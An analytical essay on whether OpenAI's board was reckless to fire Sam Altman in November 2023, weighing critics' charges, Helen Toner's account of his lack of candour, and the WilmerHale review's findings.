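# Was OpenAI's board reckless to fire Sam Altman? The criticism and Helen Toner's reply

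## The firing of Sam Altman and the case against the board

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the company's investors sided with Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board.

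Many people in business and the press concluded that the board had been reckless. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors who fired Altman, replied in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board and misled the directors until they could no longer trust him. Outsiders had very little evidence for judging the dispute in 2023, but they now have more. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new directors, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, went to trial in 2026 and brought out sworn testimony and internal records.

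### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a subsidiary that could take investment, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any excess belonged to the nonprofit.

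The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the subsidiary's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI states in the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest. The subsidiary's later operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, also puts the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

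Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors did not owe it a return, and no shareholder could vote them out. The arrangement has since changed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a simpler structure in which the nonprofit keeps control and holds equity in the business.

Departures had cut the board from eight members in 2019 to six by November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director without warning or a formal meeting.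 A majority of six is four, so the independent directors needed one more vote, which Sutskever gave them.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at about noon on Friday, minutes before they announced it publicly. In a statement on OpenAI's website, they wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered their work (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said they expected a seamless transition. They removed Brockman as chair but kept him in his job, and he resigned within hours.

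Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, issued a short statement the same day supporting the partnership and "Mira and the team". According to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), OpenAI told its staff over the weekend that it had ruled out malfeasance and anything related to its financial, business, safety or security practices as reasons for the firing, and spoke of a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board.

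By Sunday Altman was back at the company's headquarters to negotiate, and according to Fortune (2023), Murati was planning to rehire him and Brockman. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Talks about a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company, did not lead to a deal. Nadella (2023) then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft with colleagues to lead a new research team.

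On Monday the staff published a letter to the board saying they would leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman came back. Microsoft had assured them that it had a place for everyone. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the text. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 staff had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Investors were exploring legal action. The remaining directors held out and, according to a person close to the talks, were ready to find out whether the staff would really leave.

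They settled late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a seat. In messages to staff, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that an independent review would follow. Altman added that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers.

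### Did the board have sufficient grounds?

Critics charged that the directors had no sufficient reason to fire Altman, that they acted out of ideology, and that they handled the firing incompetently.

OpenAI's own staff pressed the board hardest for its reasons. They wrote to the directors that the company's leadership had asked many times for specific facts, but "you have never provided any written evidence". The weekend message to employees weakened the board's case further by ruling out most of the reasons companies fire a chief executive overnight, leaving only a complaint about communication, without an example. Meyer (2024), in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, recalled that Altman had seemed to have been wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs for no good reason".

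Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, went further. In an essay for The Information that November, he argued that founders build the best companies and that, although abuses happen, the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones. On that view, even a real fault in Altman might not have justified removing him. But this argument is about how investors should bet across many companies, and it does not fit this board well. A venture fund can absorb a bad founder because its other investments make up the loss, whereas OpenAI's directors oversaw one company and had a duty to people who held no shares in it.

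The board did not need proof of a crime to fire Altman. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, and they cannot supervise him if they cannot rely on what he tells them. A pattern of misleading the board would therefore have been a serious reason to dismiss him, and perhaps a sufficient one. But in November 2023, outsiders could not tell whether such a pattern existed.

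The 747 signatures do not settle whether the board was reckless. People signed out of loyalty, out of anger at how they had heard the news, and in many cases for money, because the firing had put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer of jobs also meant that they risked little by threatening to leave. By their own account, the signatories had not seen the board's evidence. The letter shows that the directors failed to persuade the staff, and it is good evidence that they put nothing in writing, but it is little help in judging whether they had any evidence to put there.

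### Did effective altruism drive the decision?

Khosla's essay is also the best-known source of the second charge. He called effective altruism the directors' "religion". The movement tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and part of it gives priority to the risks of advanced AI. Khosla argued that misapplying it could have set back the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title as the kind that gives a false sense of understanding how innovation works.

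Fortune (2023) compared OpenAI's case to that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX and a professed effective altruist, but granted that OpenAI's was more complicated. Journalists at the news site Semafor blamed the inexperience of the effective altruism movement, writing that its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* quotes the Semafor journalists and disputes their claim.

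Two of the directors had real ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to the movement, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. McCauley became a trustee in 2021 of the British arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. Open Philanthropy's connection with OpenAI predated Toner's. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts that the foundation gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, and that one of its executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board while married to a founder of Anthropic. Semafor counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement, but D'Angelo had held no comparable post in it.

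The charge is stronger when it rests on how such a director would weigh evidence, since a list of affiliations proves little by itself. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic will see a small lapse in a chief executive's candour as a large danger, and the commercial damage from firing him as minor. Without any bad faith, such a person might act on weaker evidence than another director would, and prepare less for the damage. The staff alleged in their letter that the board had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission", which seemed to fit this charge. Toner later had to explain the remark under oath.

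The first problem with attributing the firing to a movement is that the motion needed all four votes, and Toner and McCauley had only two. Sutskever, the chief scientist, may have shared some of their worries. Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Bloomberg, described a dispute between him and Altman over how fast to commercialise AI. But a disagreement about products is not evidence of a movement at work, and it doesn't explain D'Angelo's vote.

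The other difficulty with Khosla's criticism is that OpenAI had sought directors who put safety above revenue. When Toner joined in 2021, Altman praised her "emphasis on safety" as critical to the company's efforts, and Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks (OpenAI, 2021). The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A director who put safety first was therefore doing her job under OpenAI's structure. Khosla was really objecting to that structure, under which his own investment came second.

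Shear (2023) gave the first reply from inside the company, in a post at one in the morning on Monday 20 November, hours after he took the job. He said he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting. He wrote that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

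Shear was the board's appointee and was repeating what its members had told him, so his account is second-hand. He does not seem to have been flattering them, since he wrote in the same post that they had handled the process and communications "very badly". Some readers focused on the word "specific": the directors might have had no dispute over a particular model and still have cared about Altman's candour mainly because of what was at stake for safety. That reading is possible, but the phrase "completely different" makes it unlikely. Shear's remark about commercialisation is stronger evidence against the charge, because a board that wanted to slow the company down would hardly have hired a chief executive on those terms. The WilmerHale review later came to a similar finding on motive.

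### Was the process incompetent?

The critics had the most evidence for this charge, since much of it was public. The specialists MacLellan interviewed pointed to several failures. Evan Epstein, who directs the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco, could not believe that the board's own chair had not known about the firing beforehand, or that it had surprised Microsoft and the other big investors. Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, thought that companies do better with a larger board and more varied experience, which helps with ordinary matters such as dealing with big partners and employees. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, objected to the Friday afternoon announcement, saying that "it just looks fishy" and that it gave employees no time to take in the news.

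The board could answer some of these criticisms. It had no obligation to consult investors. Brockman was so close to Altman, who described the two as "partners in running this company", that warning him would probably have alerted Altman. Toner has since said the board kept its plan secret because it feared Altman would try to stop the vote if he knew.

That explains the silence before the vote. The directors' conduct afterwards is much harder to excuse, because Altman already knew and they still told employees, partners and the public nothing specific. They had no one ready to make their case. Their transition depended on Murati, and within two days she was trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, had changed sides by Monday. Meanwhile, The Irish Times reported that customers were approaching Anthropic and other rivals as a precaution. OpenAI's value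 lay largely in staff who could leave, so the board should have expected and prepared for a revolt when it removed a popular chief executive, but there was little sign that it had.

Not everyone blamed the directors for the collapse. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, argued that very rich people had conspired to overturn a nonprofit's personnel decision because they disliked it. Investors did put pressure on the board, but the directors knew who the investors were and what they stood to lose, so they should have planned for their opposition.

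Even a complete failure of process would not show that the decision was wrong. Pozner thought the board might have made the right call and then undermined its own goals by executing it poorly. Similarly, a director with strong beliefs about AI may still be right that the chief executive has misled her. People confused these charges in November 2023 mainly because the board stayed silent and its critics explained the firing with a theory about motive. Whether the board had grounds depended on what Altman had told the directors and withheld from them before 17 November, and for six months none of them described that publicly in any detail.

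## Helen Toner's public account and the answers to it

Toner spoke publicly soon after the firing but at first withheld the reasons for her vote. When she resigned, she posted that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, 2023). On 7 December 2023, The Wall Street Journal published her first interview (also in Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*). She told the paper that the board had acted over a lack of trust, not over safety. She declined to give specifics and did not answer questions about her dealings with Altman.

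Toner did explain her remark that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, which had alarmed the staff. During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, so it would be illegal for them not to resign at once. Toner took this as an "intimidation tactic". She said she meant that OpenAI's mission did not, by definition, require OpenAI to go on existing. That was a fair reading of the nonprofit's duties, but a tactless thing to say to executives who were trying to stop a collapse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, pointed out that the directors gave up their seats and took Altman back rather than let the company dissolve, which is good evidence that they did not want to destroy it.

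Toner gave her fullest account on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She had followed advice to stay quiet during the WilmerHale review, which had ended by then. She said that "for years" Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave four examples and said there were others she could not share.

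### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Her best-known example is that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman did not dispute this when an interviewer asked him the next day. He said the launch had been a low-key research release and nobody had expected what followed. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available for about eight months. OpenAI had finished training its successor, GPT-4, and Altman said he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan".

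Other evidence supports Altman on how small the launch seemed at the time. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 forum post that checked her claims one by one, quotes reporting by The Atlantic that many employees did not notice ChatGPT's release. Some who did notice bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Much of the shock in Toner's example comes from what ChatGPT became, which Altman could not have known when he decided whether to mention it.

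How strong her complaint is therefore depends on what the directors could expect Altman to tell them. If they had asked to know about every public release and he had agreed, he broke a promise, however few users he expected. If they had asked only about new models, the request did not cover ChatGPT, which put a chat interface on a tuned version of a model that developers could already use. Altman's reply does not settle this. A director who had spent meetings discussing a gradual release of GPT-4 might reasonably have expected to hear that a public chatbot was coming first. But Toner did not describe any rule or request that Altman had ignored, and nobody published one in 2024.

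The Atlantic also reported, in Toner's favor, that some of the employees who missed the launch worked on safety. That fits Altman's description of a minor release, but it would have troubled a board whose job was to check that OpenAI released its systems with care.

Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Yet he was "constantly" claiming, she said, to be an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI's rules restricted directors who had such an interest.

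OpenAI did not deny that Altman had owned the fund. It said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April he no longer owned it. The forum evaluation found no public statement in which Altman denied any financial interest. The closest was his statement to a US senator in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI." By OpenAI's account that was true, though he may have made a broader denial to the board in private.

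The fund is a stronger example than ChatGPT. OpenAI's explanation may be correct, since a person can hold legal title to a fund without standing to gain from it. But it only addresses whether Altman stood to profit, and Toner's charge was that he had not told the board. Directors who had to keep track of one another's interests should have heard about the arrangement from Altman himself, even if it was harmless.

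### Safety processes

Toner also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors therefore could not know how well these worked or what to change. This is potentially her most serious charge, since checking on safety was central to the board's purpose. It also had the least public evidence behind it in 2024. She named no process or date, and neither Altman nor OpenAI answered it specifically.

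*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a concrete case that emerged later, in an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 had approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman's statement, unlike a complaint about silence, can be checked against a record.

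### The October 2023 paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers. They wrote that the launch of ChatGPT had created a "sense of urgency inside major tech companies", which then rushed out their own products. They also wrote that Anthropic had avoided "stoking the flames of AI hype" by holding back its chatbot. Altman objected that a director had criticised the company in public while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote in an email quoted by Futurism. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

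Altman's complaint was reasonable, since a chief executive may object when a director publicly compares the company unfavourably with a rival, and may ask the other directors whether she should stay. Toner said the paper's substance had nothing to do with the firing. She alleged that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to get her removed.

Press accounts broadly agree on what Altman did but describe it differently. The New York Times reported that he had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley, when they asked her, called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said only that he had left one director with a "misleading perception" of another's view. The New Yorker's source accused him of playing directors off against each other by lying about what they thought, and said he had done such things for years. According to The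 Decoder, Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, and saw the talks as a normal boardroom debate. On 29 May 2024 he said of Toner's account in general, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events."

By then, only Toner had made the accusation under her own name. The directors had compared notes on their conversations with Altman but had not published the notes. Altman may have misheard McCauley or turned a lukewarm remark into support. Still, this incident is better evidence than the others on Toner's list, because the directors could ask McCauley whether Altman had described her opinion correctly.

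The dispute also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone. She answered that the directors were already seriously discussing firing him when the dispute occurred in late October. That makes it unlikely that she started the process to save her seat. But she still had a conflict of interest, since she was judging the honesty of a man who was trying to remove her from the board.

### The executives' reports and the decision not to warn Altman

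By Toner's account, the directors already distrusted Altman, and conversations with two executives, mostly in October 2023, led them to decide to fire him. The executives told the board that they could not trust Altman, that he had created a toxic atmosphere, and that they did not think he should lead the company to AGI. They used the phrase "psychological abuse", saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change, and sent screenshots and other documents.

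Toner did not name the executives who had raised concerns, but The New York Times had already identified them as Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever's lawyer had said it was "categorically false" that Sutskever had approached the board. Murati's lawyer had said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. Murati told staff that directors had asked her for feedback and that she had given them only criticisms Altman already knew.

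Both denials cover only who approached whom and what the executives wanted to happen, not whether they had complaints. If Murati was one of the two executives, her version conflicts with Toner's, because Toner said that both thought Altman was the wrong person for the job. Toner added that they had since tried to play down what they had told the board. The screenshots could have settled much of this, but nobody published them in 2024.

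Murati has since defended her part in bringing Altman back. In San Francisco in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. That view is compatible with her having told the directors everything Toner described.

Toner said the board gave Altman no warning because the directors expected him to do everything in his power to undermine them if he had "any inkling" of their plan. They told almost no one except their lawyers. His quick return shows that they were right about how hard he would fight. The forum evaluation replies that any chief executive may contest a dismissal, and that the board lost because it failed to persuade the people it needed.

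Secrecy also meant that the directors voted without hearing Altman's response to the executives' reports, a drawback Toner did not discuss. They could have sent him written questions about one or two incidents, without revealing that his job was at stake, and compared his answers with the documents. This might have alerted him, but it would have given the board evidence to show staff on the Monday.

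Toner said fear had also helped to produce the near-unanimous staff letter, because employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics. Altman saw the letter as a remarkable sign of support. At Davos in January 2024 he said that leaving "would have torched everyone's equity", as Fortune (2024) reported. Both explanations of the letter may be partly right. Departing staff had risked losing their vested equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI, which gives some support to Toner's claim that people were afraid to speak. Altman apologised for those terms in May 2024 and said he had not known about them.

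### A pattern or a series of misunderstandings?

Toner's central argument is based on a pattern of incidents rather than any one example. She said that Altman could always give an "innocuous sounding explanation" for a single incident, but that after years of such incidents all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She called this "completely unworkable" for a board.

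The reasoning is sound in principle. Suppose that each incident is twice as likely if Altman habitually misled the board as if he was merely careless. One incident then favours dishonesty by only 2 to 1, but four independent incidents favour it by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1. A director who initially saw a one-in-five chance that he was dishonest would now put it at four in five, even though every incident still had a possible innocent explanation.

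The same arithmetic shows how the argument can fail. Incidents that are equally likely under either explanation add no evidence, no matter how many there are, and the ChatGPT launch is close to being one of these. The incidents also have to be a fair sample, and a director who already distrusts Altman will remember the times he left something out more readily than the times he reported fully. Several stories that trace back to the same two or three people should not count as separate evidence.

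A careless chief executive would sometimes make mistakes that hurt his own case, such as telling the board he lacked a safety approval that he had, whereas one who was misleading the board would err mostly in his own favour. Someone who has misunderstood also usually changes his practice once the directors tell him what they expect. Toner said the board had tried for some time to improve its structures and processes, but she did not say whether anyone had told Altman plainly that his candour was in question. The best evidence would be specific statements that directors had checked against records, along with similar reports from people who had not compared accounts.

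Some independent reports also accused Altman of deception. Geoffrey Irving, who worked under Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote under his own name that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him "on various occasions". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (April 2026) described memos in which several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, alleged deception. Amodei's account calls for some caution because he now runs Anthropic, a competitor he left OpenAI to co-found. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, thought that Toner's remarks alone might have passed for sour grapes, but noted that other people were making damaging accusations against Altman that same month.

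Toner weakened her case when she cited Altman's earlier jobs. She said that he had been "fired" from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran before OpenAI. Paul Graham, its co-founder, replied that the firm had asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and that Altman had agreed to leave. Some commenters on the forum evaluation thought that such an ultimatum amounts to a firing, but Graham was there, while Toner was relying on press reports. She also repeated a Wall Street Journal report that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the events were more than ten years old.

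The forum evaluation ended slightly more favourable to Altman than it began, largely because Toner had produced no "smoking gun" and had been wrong about Y Combinator. Its demand for decisive proof of misconduct is too strict for judging the board's decision. If a chief executive repeatedly gives his board wrong information about safety approvals, the directors cannot do their job, whether he is deceiving them or just careless. But Toner accused Altman of lying, which implies intent, and what she made public in 2024 is better evidence that he was unreliable than that he lied.

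### The exchange in The Economist

Two days before the podcast appeared, Toner and McCauley published an essay in The Economist arguing that AI companies cannot govern themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They stood by the firing and wrote that senior leaders had described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. They also complained that OpenAI had not released the report of the WilmerHale review to employees, the press or the public.

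Taylor and Summers, by then directors of OpenAI, replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They did not accept the claims, and said the review they had commissioned had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Like Altman, they said ChatGPT was a research project built on an existing model. They had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, a phrase that *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (Business Insider, 2024) also quoted. In a statement to the podcast, Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues".

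Much of this reply did not address Toner's argument. She had said since December 2023 that the board did not fire Altman over safety. Her complaint was about candour: he had misinformed the directors about safety processes. Taylor and Summers did offer first-hand evidence of his candour, but it came from the months after he had been fired and reinstated, when he had good reason to keep his new directors well informed, so it is weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board.

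### What Toner has said since

Toner returned to the subject in 2025 in *Helen Toner*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution. She said she still owed OpenAI confidentiality as a former director, that lawyers might compare her public statements with one another in continuing legal proceedings, and that a fuller account would involve people unnecessarily. She denied holding back some worse secret and said that what remained was mostly "boring detail" that would not change the overall picture.

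Reuters reported in November 2023 that staff had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*, and that the letter had contributed to Altman's firing. Q* was part of the research that later produced OpenAI's reasoning models. Toner called the Reuters story "totally false" and said the directors knew about the research but had received no such letter.

Toner has been much less forthcoming about the board's mistakes. When The Wall Street Journal asked in 2023 whether she would have done anything differently, she declined to comment except to say that her intentions had been good. In the 2024 and 2025 interviews she defended the decision and the secrecy, but did not say how the directors should have prepared for the staff's reaction or why they gave employees no examples once Altman knew he had been fired.

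## The WilmerHale review

Nearly three months before Toner's podcast interview, the law firm WilmerHale finished an inquiry for OpenAI into the firing. Its lawyers could question directors and executives from both sides, which no journalist had managed to do. OpenAI published a short summary of their findings on 8 March 2024.

### Mandate and method

Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, commissioned the review and oversaw it as a Special Committee. After interviewing several law firms, they announced on 8 December 2023 that they had chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Taylor promised "an effective and timely review".

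According to OpenAI's summary, the review covered the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and his and Brockman's removal from the board. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews with prior directors, their advisers, executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior board and others it identified itself. After several briefings from the lawyers, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board expressed full confidence in both.

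The inquiry was substantial, but OpenAI did not list the issues WilmerHale examined. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers checked the incidents Toner later described, such as Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund or what he told the board about safety processes.

### Findings on the board's reasons

WilmerHale found that the firing was a "consequence of a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the prior board. The directors' public statement of 17 November had been so vague that people suspected them of hiding the real reason, but WilmerHale concluded that it accurately set out their decision and their reasons. Both findings bear on the charge that the board had no sufficient grounds.

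However, the statement would still be a true account of why the directors fired Altman even if they had wrongly believed that he was misleading them. OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had been candid. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal.

The omission is slight evidence against Altman. OpenAI's new directors were backing him, so they would have had good reason to publish a finding that the prior board's distrust was baseless. But they also had reasons to publish as little as possible, because Musk had already sued the company and a detailed account of either side's conduct could have started new disputes with the people it described.

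WilmerHale also found that the decision did not stem from worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing AI, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This counts against the charge that effective altruism drove the firing, because directors who fired Altman to slow down AI would have had safety or the pace of development among their reasons. Shear had said much the same in November 2023, but he was relying on what the directors told him, whereas WilmerHale had also interviewed other witnesses and read the documents. The directors' beliefs about AI may still have made them less tolerant of a chief executive they could not rely on, but that is a much weaker accusation than Khosla's.

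The same finding counts against the rumours that the board had discovered a financial scandal. It concerns only why the directors acted, so it is not an assessment of OpenAI's safety. It also doesn't contradict Toner, because WilmerHale's list covers what OpenAI told outsiders, not what Altman told his own board. Taylor and Summers nevertheless cited it against her later in The Economist.

### Findings on the process

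WilmerHale's findings on the process support the charge of incompetence. The firm found that the directors acted on an "abridged timeframe", without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance for Altman to address their concerns. They did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. They believed it would ease "internal management challenges", which fits Toner's account of the executives' complaints.

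The lack of a full inquiry is more serious than the lack of notice. Toner's reason for secrecy may excuse the lack of notice, but a fuller inquiry would have protected the directors from their own mistakes, since they were relying heavily on two executives. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, later criticised the process under oath.

This finding also seems at odds with the board's claim in its November statement that it had followed a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale said the statement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, but evidently did not think the process had been thorough.

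Whether the directors were reckless depends partly on what they foresaw. In the strict sense, a reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. WilmerHale's finding suggests that the directors did not knowingly endanger the company, because they did not see how large the risk was, but it also suggests that they judged the risk poorly.

### "Did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale's last finding was that the prior board "acted within its broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board was allowed to fire him but not obliged to, which doesn't settle whether firing him was wise.

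A board is allowed to fire a chief executive because of poor results, a disagreement about strategy or a loss of confidence. It is obliged to only in extreme cases, for example if it learns that he is stealing from the company. Dismissing a chief executive after three disappointing years would be within the board's discretion but not required, and the decision could turn out to be excellent or disastrous.

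Whether firing Altman was wise depends on how badly he had misled the board, if he had, and whether something milder might have worked, such as a formal warning or written rules about what he had to report. OpenAI published nothing on either point. The answer also depends on how likely the company was to survive his removal, and WilmerHale found that the directors had misjudged the danger to the company.

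WilmerHale could have reached the second part of its finding even if it concluded that Altman had lied to the board. The lawyers may not have thought that such a lie always obliges a board to fire its chief executive. A board could reasonably keep a chief executive who had lied to it if it thought that losing him would do more harm. The finding does make it unlikely that WilmerHale uncovered anything as grave as fraud.

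Some news reports treated the finding as an exoneration. Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, wrote that WilmerHale had found the removal "wasn't warranted", and Gerut wrote that it had found the board "should not have fired Altman". OpenAI's summary contains neither conclusion. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) also goes beyond the summary, but the article was more careful and began by saying that Altman had been cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". The Japan Times printed the same wording.

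### How each side responded

Altman came out of the review with the new board's full confidence and his seat as a director. "I'm pleased this whole thing is over," he told reporters, according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. He complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He also apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He did not name her in the quoted remarks, but the description fits his dispute with Toner over her October 2023 paper.

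Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement the same day, wishing the new board well and hoping it would hold OpenAI to its mission. They added that, as they had told WilmerHale's lawyers, "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They gave no examples and did not claim that WilmerHale agreed with them. But the statement shows they had taken these complaints to the investigators well before Toner made hers public in detail.

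The review also partly supported the prior directors, confirming their stated reason for firing Altman and their right to act on it. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the board "acted in good faith", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's written summary. Good faith means that the directors honestly believed they were serving OpenAI's mission and were not using Altman's candour as a pretext, but they could still have acted hastily. Taylor also said that trust had broken down with both Altman and Brockman, whereas the summary mentions only a breakdown with Altman.

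Each side could therefore cite a different part of the result in its favor. Altman's supporters could point out that his conduct had not required his removal, and the prior directors could reply that they had been entitled to remove him and had been honest about their reasons.

### Changes to the board and its rules

Along with the review, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would join: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. That brought the board to seven members. OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and new committees, including one on mission and strategy.

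Some of these changes addressed weaknesses that the firing had exposed. Executives had taken complaints about Altman to individual directors in private, and a hotline gives staff a more formal way to raise concerns. A stricter conflict-of-interest policy might have brought Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund to the board's attention earlier. But OpenAI did not link any of the changes to a particular finding, or say whether the new guidelines specified what a chief executive must tell the board, which had been the main subject of the dispute.

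### Was the review independent?

There are good reasons to take the review seriously. Taylor and Summers had not been directors when the board fired Altman, so they had no vote of their own to defend. WilmerHale heard from executives and members of the prior board, including those critical of Altman. Its findings also do not read like a simple defence of the client's chief executive, since they confirmed that the board was within its rights and had described its reasons accurately.

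Taylor said that the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That board included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in November. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have thought that the firing was justified at the time but that repeating it in March would wreck the company.

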